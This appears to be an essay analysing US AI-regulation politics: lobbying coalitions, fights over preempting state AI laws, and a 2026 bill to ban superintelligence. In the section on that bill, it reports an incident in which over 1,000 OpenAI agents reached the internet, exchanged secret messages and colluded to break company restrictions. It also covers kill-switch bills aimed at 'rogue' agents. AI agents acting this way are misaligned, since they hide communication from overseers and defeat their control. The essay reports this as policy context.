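A mixed coalition gives lawmakers information that money cannot. If only computer scientists ask for a law, a senator may suspect that it serves their own interests. If farmers, nurses and churches also ask for it, the senator can infer that it has broad support and will not anger an important group in the state. A mixed coalition also reaches more lawmakers, since a union may have influence in one district and a church in another.

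*Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz's 2017 dissertation, measures the variety of a bill's supporters based on how many different industries, causes and social identities the supporting organisations represent, then subtracts the variety of its opponents. In a later article, which he summarised in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz studied more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters were varied. Contributions from the supporters' political action committees made no detectable difference, and large coalitions did slightly worse than small ones of similar variety. Variety helped most when different parties controlled Congress and the White House.

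Lorenz attributed this to the shortage of committee time. A chair doesn't want to waste a hearing on a bill that will fail on the floor, and varied support is an early sign that a bill may pass. He illustrated this with two Republican bills from Trump's first term. The health care bill, whose opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters, failed. The tax cut passed. It had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters were more varied.

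This is encouraging for an alliance of unions, clergy, parents and scientists, with some qualifications. Lorenz's records came from an organisation that tracked groups' public positions and did not choose bills at random. A bill that gets through committee is also still far from being enacted, and a chair who dislikes a ban will not schedule it just because its supporters are varied. Opponents can recruit unlikely allies too. If building trades unions, hospitals and military contractors all spoke against a ban, the coalition's advantage on Lorenz's measure would shrink even if none of its members left.

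Mixed coalitions also have disadvantages. Allies who disagree have to bargain over wording, and often end up with a demand so vague that a lawmaker can agree to it and do nothing. Each member may also leave the work to the others, which is Olson's free-rider problem within the coalition. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) adds a risk to reputation, since supporters may not forgive a group for working with certain allies. Junk studied lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries, where a typical mixed coalition joined business associations with campaign groups. The paper's abstract reports that uniform coalitions were more successful on issues that attracted little attention, and mixed coalitions on issues that attracted a lot.

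A ban on superintelligence now attracts a lot of attention, so Junk's result favours the mixed coalition. But few people would follow a committee's argument over how the same bill should measure a model's capabilities. A handful of companies with the same technical interest would have the advantage in that argument, and a lenient enough definition of superintelligence could undo the ban.

How allies differ also matters. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined the comments that organisations jointly submitted on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies were significantly more likely to follow comments from organisationally diverse coalitions, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Dwidar illustrated organisational diversity with a business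 such as Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and bipartisan diversity with the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association.

Applied to AI, this would mean that Bannon and Sanders attract more press than influence, and that the coalition's strength comes from combining unions, churches and scientists. That probably understates the two men's influence in Congress. Agency officials do not face voters, but a Republican senator considering a ban needs to know whether Republican voters will tolerate it, and Bannon's support is relevant to that. Partisan variety may also help inside a coalition. Heaney and Leifeld argued in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan alliance if they think its breadth makes it likely to win.

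Other research on federal rules is less encouraging. In a second study by Dwidar, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, groups that spoke for people with overlapping disadvantages gained nothing from working in a coalition in itself, but they did gain when the coalition was organisationally diverse or had money. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions did better when they enlisted more members of Congress, but that members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business and other private interests.

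The coalition against superintelligence lacks such a business partner. In one of Baumgartner's cases, environmentalists and car makers both supported the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to reduce sulphur in petrol. Because of this joint support and the strong scientific evidence, the oil refineries had trouble arguing against the plan. The Future of Life Institute understandably kept the AI industry out of its New Orleans meeting, but it could still look for allies in industries that superintelligence might harm, such as insurance or publishing.

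### Bootleggers and Baptists

Moral campaigners and businesses sometimes want the same law for different reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, introduced a theory of this pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The name comes from American laws that limited the sale of alcohol. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws restricted their legal competitors. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to act, while the bootleggers profit from the result. The two groups need not meet or even approve of each other.

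Sacks's accusation that Anthropic seeks "regulatory capture" casts the company as a bootlegger. The theory fits some of what laboratory leaders ask for. Compulsory testing, for example, would burden start-ups most, and safety campaigners supply the moral case for it. But a bootlegger wants rules that hurt competitors more than himself. Dario Amodei's proposal would also let the government block risky training, which would most burden the few companies at the frontier, including his own. A cynic could reply that Amodei does not expect Congress to grant that power. Both sincere fear and self-interest would lead a company to ask for tests, so the request does not reveal its motive. Lobbying for a rule that hurts the company more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

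The theory fits a prohibition much worse. Bootleggers could keep selling alcohol when the shops had to close, but a ban on superintelligence would stop every company that obeyed it. A company that had fallen behind might still welcome a law that held back the leader, and the leading companies might like to sell today's models for years without paying for the next generation. However, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the call for a prohibition, which is what one would expect if they thought a ban would lose them money.

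Unions fit the bootlegger role better, though the comparison is uncomfortable for the coalition. Yandle asked what industry and labour each wanted from regulators, and his answer, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), was "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses". A union that supports a ban on superintelligence to save jobs has an economic interest in the rule, while the clergy in the coalition have a moral one. On this reading, the coalition already contains both bootleggers and Baptists. But the unions, unlike bootleggers, state their interest openly, and many voters find protecting workers' livelihoods a respectable reason.

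In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude". Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* criticizes the 1983 article for leaving out voters, and a later version for treating them mainly as dupes. This is a serious omission for AI, where voters' anger about data centres and chatbots seems to have made the industry's money less useful. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who served in several administrations, found that which moral arguments succeed depends heavily on who is in power. This gives a mixed coalition an advantage, because it can send a pastor to lobby one administration and a union president to lobby the next.

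### How far the findings apply to a ban

None of these studies covered AI, and most of the bills and rules in them didn't threaten anyone's main business. A company that loses a fight over Medicaid payments can adjust its prices and keep operating. But a frontier lab barred from building superintelligence would lose the goal that has attracted much of its investment, so it would have reason to spend far more than usual to prevent a ban. The large gaps in resources that Baumgartner's team found on only 19 issues could then become normal. The team's data also predate the 2010 court decisions that led to super PACs. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground.

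The advantage of existing policy should apply to superintelligence better than the findings about money do, because it comes from the number of stages at which a bill can fail, and a more controversial bill faces at least as many. This advantage hurts the coalition when the coalition seeks a ban and helps when it defends state AI laws, as the votes in Congress against overriding those laws illustrate. Trump reduces that benefit by supporting preemption. He also opposes a ban, which puts him on the industry's side in both fights, and an opposed administration badly hurt both challengers and defenders of existing policy in Baumgartner's estimates. Those estimates rest on 12 issues where an administration attacked existing policy and 18 where an administration defended it, too few for a forecast about something as unusual as superintelligence.

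Challengers also weaken themselves by disagreeing. On 22 of the 98 issues, groups that wanted change sought competing changes, while the defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side. Supporters of a permanent ban, a conditional ban and a slowdown could split in the same way, while the companies only need to agree to oppose all three.

Most of the advocates in Baumgartner's study had time to wait. Lobbying continued for six years or more on 62 of the issues, and when policy finally changed, it usually changed substantially. The coalition has been asking for a prohibition only since October 2025, so the lack of a federal law so far doesn't show that it is unusually weak. But a farm lobby that loses one year can bring the same bill back in the next Congress, while the coalition may not get a second attempt if a company builds superintelligence in the meantime.

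## The fight over state AI laws

From May 2025, AI companies and their Republican allies repeatedly tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. By December 2026, Congress had enacted none of their proposals. Several people who now campaign against superintelligence, including Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Megan Garcia, opposed them. The state laws they were defending cover matters such as deepfakes and safety reporting, and none prohibits superintelligence. Still, they have fought the industry in Congress more often over this issue than over any other, and with the clearest result.

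### Why the two sides care about preemption

A model released online is available in all 50 states, so its developer has to follow each state's rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in the summer of 2025 and nearly 1,000 more on the way. The industry's trade groups argued that this patchwork would slow American companies down and help China. Following many different laws is a real burden, especially for a start-up without a legal department, but a company can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere instead of making 50 versions of its product. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many other industries already manage with varying state and local rules, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Uniform rules also can't have been the industry's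 only aim, because the moratorium it backed in 2025 would have put nothing in place of the state laws.

Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on matters such as AI-generated sexual images of children. State officials wanted to protect their authority as well as their laws, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the moratorium "federal overreach". Populist conservatives distrusted technology companies, partly because they believed that social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic. Groups worried about advanced AI wanted states to be free to respond to dangers that had not yet appeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised a more general argument, that experiments in different states are worth more than uniformity while the technology is changing fast.

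### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Donald Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause banning states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people noticed the clause at first. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition picked up only after the House had voted.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with 50 votes and the vice president's, instead of the 60 that most bills need. Each provision must directly affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States could share in a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they did not regulate AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that his wording put all $42 billion of a federal broadband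 programme at risk. Axios (2025) reported that campaigners spread her warning. Cruz's condition avoided the 60-vote rule but gave senators from rural states a new reason to object.

The American Innovators Network, a pro-technology group, contacted Senate offices and organised emails, calls and texts in favour of the moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, opposed the moratorium and prepared advertisements for conservative television viewers that referred to Cruz's past alarm about AI "going rogue". Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side. David Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported the moratorium, but Mike Davis,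 a conservative activist, said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness without consent and some deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. But a law was exempt only if it placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems.

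More than 130 organisations attacked that test in a joint statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. They argued that states wrote many of these laws specifically to deal with AI, so the laws burden AI by design and would fail the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, said even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, might not survive. Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole clause.

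At 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to delete Cruz's clause. Cruz himself voted for deletion, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

### Why 99 senators voted the same way

A count from four days before the vote suggests a much closer contest than the final margin does. The Texas Tribune found then that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to remove the clause, along with four Republicans: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. That makes 51 votes at most, or 52 with Susan Collins of Maine, who later co-sponsored the amendment, according to Inside Privacy. Three other amendments received exactly 50 votes that night and failed, according to the Senate's log. On these numbers, if Blackburn had kept to her deal and brought one colleague with her, Cruz could have won.

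About 47 of the 99 votes therefore came from Republicans who had not publicly committed to deleting the clause. Some may have quietly disliked it, as John Cornyn of Texas seems to have done. But StateScoop reported that the moratorium had lost virtually all support before the vote, and once it was going to lose, a senator gained nothing by defending it on the record against Republican governors. This explains most of the margin, but not why the clause was losing.

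Loyalty to their states gave Republicans a reason to object to the moratorium. Cornyn was concerned about a new Texas AI law, and Blackburn about Tennessee's protections for children and artists. But loyalty alone doesn't explain the timing, since Blackburn accepted the deal on Sunday and rejected it on Monday with no change in Tennessee's laws. Cruz also represents Texas, and he wrote the moratorium even though it put the state's new law at risk.

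The pressure had grown by Monday night. Campaigners had found the weakness in the exemption, and Davis had used Bannon's show to ask viewers to call their senators. Davis later said that Google and Meta had "AI amnesty in the bag" that morning, as quoted in The Dallas Express. He has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the sequence of events supports his account. Coalition pressure and state loyalty probably worked together, because the campaigners' most effective argument to Blackburn was that the deal would hurt Tennessee.

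The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, gave the coalition less credit, attributing the moratorium's defeat to bad drafting and procedural trouble. The drafting clearly mattered, since the threat to broadband money and the "burden" test both arose from the wording. A cleaner text might have kept Blackburn's support. The vote is therefore good evidence that the coalition can defeat a badly written proposal in a closely divided Senate, but much weaker evidence that 99 senators oppose preemption.

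### The defence bill, and why blocking is easier

Republican leaders soon tried again, and by 19 November 2025 they were circulating new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which few members want to vote against. This time Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard. But in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for the preemption language, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

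The attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed without Congress having to vote on it. A defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so party leaders put the whole bill at risk if they add a provision that a large minority will not accept. LawAI, a research institute, had judged the attempt unlikely to succeed because a preemption law would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster, and the industry and the many groups on both sides might never agree on terms.

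Groups opposed the Blackburn–Cruz deal for different reasons. In their statements, the west coast dockworkers' union wanted states to protect jobs from automation, a road-safety group was worried about self-driving vehicles, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to restricting states while no comprehensive federal law existed. These groups would have struggled to write a national AI law together, but to block the moratorium, each only had to prefer the existing laws to the proposed text.

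The variety also made it harder to end the alliance's opposition by satisfying one group. Cruz's concessions on children and likenesses offered the dockworkers nothing, so they had no reason to stop lobbying when Blackburn did.

That advantage disappears when the same groups want to pass something, such as a ban on superintelligence. They would then have to agree on the details that their shared statements leave open, and any group that disliked the result could stop helping. Both episodes fit this argument, but it is based more on how legislation works than on evidence from them. Reconciliation is a partial exception, since opponents needed a majority to remove a clause that was already in the bill.

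### The executive order

Trump then bypassed Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, a condition much like the one Cruz had tried to impose. The order needed only Trump's signature, so the coalition had no committee to lobby or Republican senator to win over.

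But an order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued this since the week of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state law stays in force until Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or a federal agency validly displaces it with authority from Congress. The administration has therefore relied on lawsuits, funding and legal theories. On 1 July 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Such a statement is the agency's opinion, and a court can reject it.

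The administration has come closest to a victory in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped, but the order does not fully explain the change, because Colorado had postponed the act in the summer of 2025, before the order existed.

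Other states were less cautious. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, June 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. After a year, the order had not stopped state legislation, although it may have helped weaken a prominent law without a court victory. If other states also rewrite their laws rather than fight the federal government in court, the coalition will have to defend those laws one state at a time, and its strength in the Senate will not help.

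### Preemption with something attached

A blocked proposal can also return attached to something popular, as preemption did with child safety. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Protecting children was the first of its seven priorities, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Blackburn drafted a bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that combined a national rulebook with protections for children and artists. She had objected to losing Tennessee's protections without getting federal ones, which her draft would have supplied. As the midterm elections approached, lobbyists made a last push for preemption while the White House tried to link it to child safety, according to Nguyen's *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections*.

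It was easy for lawmakers to oppose a moratorium that gave states nothing in return. A bill that combines preemption with child protection is dangerous for the coalition because lawmakers who vote against it have to explain why they rejected the protection. Garcia has ruled out such a trade, but if other bereaved parents accepted it, senators could cite their support to justify voting yes.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different exchange, pairing preemption of state laws with federal safety rules. Their draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people and businesses use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).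 The largest developers would have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

California would have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content, according to the Office of Lori Trahan (2026). Federal standards would also have replaced the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said these laws would be "federalized", but that would still have taken the decisions away from the states.

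Americans for Responsible Innovation had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state that week, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill would make federal rules a maximum for states rather than a minimum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

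The sponsors changed their position and formally introduced a replacement bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists what states could still do, including protecting minors and applying their general laws to AI companies. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. This power is far short of a prohibition, but it is closer to what safety researchers want than anything in the state laws.

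Critics split over the narrower bill. Nat Purser, who had worried about the first draft, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date in comments published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledged the progress but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Child-safety groups had less reason to fight, since the bill spared laws protecting minors and, according to Trahan's summary, did not repeat the "burden" test that had sunk the 2025 deal. The bill still preempted the laws that matter most to people who fear superintelligence. If a sponsor keeps narrowing a bill this way, the safety groups could eventually be left to oppose it alone, or be won over by the federal powers in the bill.

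The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced and had not reached a House vote by December. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. By then Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that their control could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

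On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that answers Carson's complaint. It would set a federal floor, overriding only state laws less protective than the bill. Companies could fight in court for years over which laws count as more protective. They would also still face different rules in different states, so they have little reason to support the bill. Even with Democratic majorities, the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

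## The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence and the votes it needs

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios noted that OpenAI released a new model called Astra the same day. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill's text on 23 September, while Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington. To protect state AI laws, the coalition only had to block other people's proposals, but it would need to get this bill passed.

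### What the bill would do

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would make it illegal to build or deploy a system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

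Sanders and Casar's early summary of the first test included systems that "match" human performance, but the bill as unveiled requires a system to exceed it, according to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A system only as good as an ordinary office worker would therefore fall outside the first test, which makes the ban less useful to union members who fear replacement. The threshold is still lower than in the preamble to the 2025 statement. The ban's reach depends heavily on whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field. If it means an average adult, the leading companies may already be close to the limit.

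The second test resembles the one in Alex Sobel's British bill. Both are hard to apply because somebody must judge what a system could do before it is finished.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar described systems with these abilities as banned. But Stan described self-modification as a warning sign, and under the sponsors' early summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

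The difference could matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Bernie Sanders's Senate office cited an incident disclosed in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Agents like these arguably deceive humans already, so a strict reading would outlaw models that companies are using now. A looser reading would let a company keep the model if it trained it to stop behaving this way.

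A separate clause would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would cover practically everything a frontier lab trains. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

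Tying the end of the pause to staffing creates odd incentives. The companies would want a regulator as soon as possible. A president who disliked the law could appoint people who would write weak rules quickly, and one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

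### How it differs from the 2025 statement

| Subject | 2025 statement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Developing superintelligence | Developing or deploying it |
| When the prohibition ends | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Never, unless Congress repeals it |
| Other advanced AI | Not covered | Paused until a department is staffed and has rules, then subject to approval |
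| Early warning signs | Not covered | Precursor abilities, such as deceiving humans |
| Who enforces it | Not specified | A cabinet department, advised by a board of experts |
| Penalties | None | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | The government must pursue agreements to ban superintelligence, supported by export controls |

The statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed, but the bill would ban it permanently. The bill's conditional pause applies only to less capable systems. That pause would end when administrative conditions were met, without requiring agreement from scientists or the public.

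Someone could therefore sign the statement in good faith and vote against the bill. A scientist who hopes to build superintelligence safely in 20 years might object to the permanent ban, while a conservative might object to the department. In practice, the "permanent" ban would last until a later Congress repealed it, which is a rough test of public consent. But repeal would have to go through the same stages as the original law, so the ban could remain in force after the public stopped supporting it.

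### Who endorsed it and who did not

Most of the supporters named by the sponsors work on AI. The Associated Press reported that experts and current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which supports a long ban but not obviously a permanent one.

Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Roll Call's account of the launch mentions a Republican cosponsor, a union or a church, though some may have endorsed the bill since. A Republican senator or the AFL-CIO would have been the most valuable name the sponsors could announce, and they had three weeks between the announcement and the launch to find one. Unions have a particular reason to hesitate over the pause, because halting the training of today's largest models could reduce demand for the data centres that building trades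 workers are putting up.

Steve Bannon's position on the bill is unclear. He appeared with Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly eight days before the launch, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) described the two as agreeing that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. That does not mean Bannon supports a permanent ban, let alone a new cabinet department, which populist conservatives who distrust government would find hard to accept. He and Sanders also disagree about China.

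The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigned against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, declined to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had asked Trump and Xi for an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI. His answer matters because his group advertises to conservatives, the voters two progressive sponsors are least able to reach. On the day of the launch, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also did not call for a ban. He called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

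The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank and one of the bill's outright opponents, called the ban "a profound mistake" on the day it was announced, saying it would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar's answer is that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. This answers only part of the objection, because the bill would pause the most capable general models.

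### What Johnson and Trump object to

House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies in September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and added that they should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had also urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. After he and Trump met AI executives at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

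Casar replied that letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders's office says none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. This answers Johnson's first point well, given the competitive pressure Max Tegmark described.

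Trump's objection is broader. He has called the danger a "hoax" and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) cites a post in which he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people who call for regulation are usually more believable when it would ruin them than when they would profit from it.

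The president has also begun to call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". If the habit spreads, it could hurt the bill more than his arguments do. A voter who hears him call the AI on her phone "superintelligence" may think that Sanders wants to ban that too.

Both men say that restrictions would let China win. The sponsors point to a clause requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. But American companies would have to pause immediately, even if no agreement had been reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Export controls could slow Chinese developers in the meantime by limiting their access to advanced chips, but would not stop them. Delaying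 the pause until China accepted the same limits would address the objection better, but would also let either government block the pause by refusing to negotiate.

### Narrower bills

Several bipartisan bills would require much less. The oldest of those under consideration in September was S. 2938, by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess risks, including loss of control. The senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley said the bill would put "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally. At a hearing on 30 September he went further and called for legislation to make companies liable for attacks by their AI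 agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) said this position set him against much of his party and the White House.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried the fastest route to passing a bill on 16 September, when he asked the Senate for unanimous consent. This needs no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. His bill, which Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) called the AI Emergency Button Act, would require AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue systems. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the companies would control the switch.

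Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He said the next day that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate the rules, and that it would be "crazy" to act without doing so, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, Paul had helped the coalition as one of four Republicans ready to delete the moratorium on state AI laws. The two positions are consistent for someone who wants Washington to leave both states and companies alone. The coalition therefore cannot assume that the senators who helped it block preemption are likely to vote for a federal law.

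Paul's objection shows only what one senator thinks. Kennedy's explanation was more discouraging: "There’s no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say."

In the House, a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require a kill switch, but it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has gone to committee. Trahan told the Pro-Human Assembly that the act should "just be the start".

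Senate leaders have their own draft. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released the details and doubted the bill would get "any traction". That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. If Republican leaders accepted a power to block models, they would concede the principle that Johnson rejects, though the executive would still decide whether to block each model.

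None of these bills has become law, and they and the superintelligence ban will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan's version of 19 November, which would set minimum federal rules and let states go further, is the clearest House plan for the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had already cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Before the election, Lieu suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Such committees can hold hearings and keep an issue in the news, but usually cannot send a bill to the floor.

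Supporters of a ban will have to decide how to respond to these plans. A testing programme could produce evidence that persuades Congress to go further, but it could also persuade members that they have already dealt with the problem. That risk is greater with a weak bill like Kennedy's, which lets the company that profits from running a system decide whether to shut it down.

### How many Republicans each step needs

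If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then a simple majority. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Control requires at least 218 seats in the House and 51 in the Senate, where the Republican vice president would break a tie. The table starts from those minimums, counting independents who sit with the Democrats. Each additional Democratic seat reduces the number of Republicans needed by one, if that member supports the bill.

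| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes | Republicans needed if about one Democrat in ten votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 22 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 9 | 14 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 72 | 94 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 | 21 |

The first row shows that, because of the election, Democrats can bring a ban to the House floor and pass it without any Republican votes, and Johnson will no longer decide what gets a vote. But they would need to stay almost completely united, and the Democrats who prefer Trahan's or Khanna's approach have not said they would vote for a ban.

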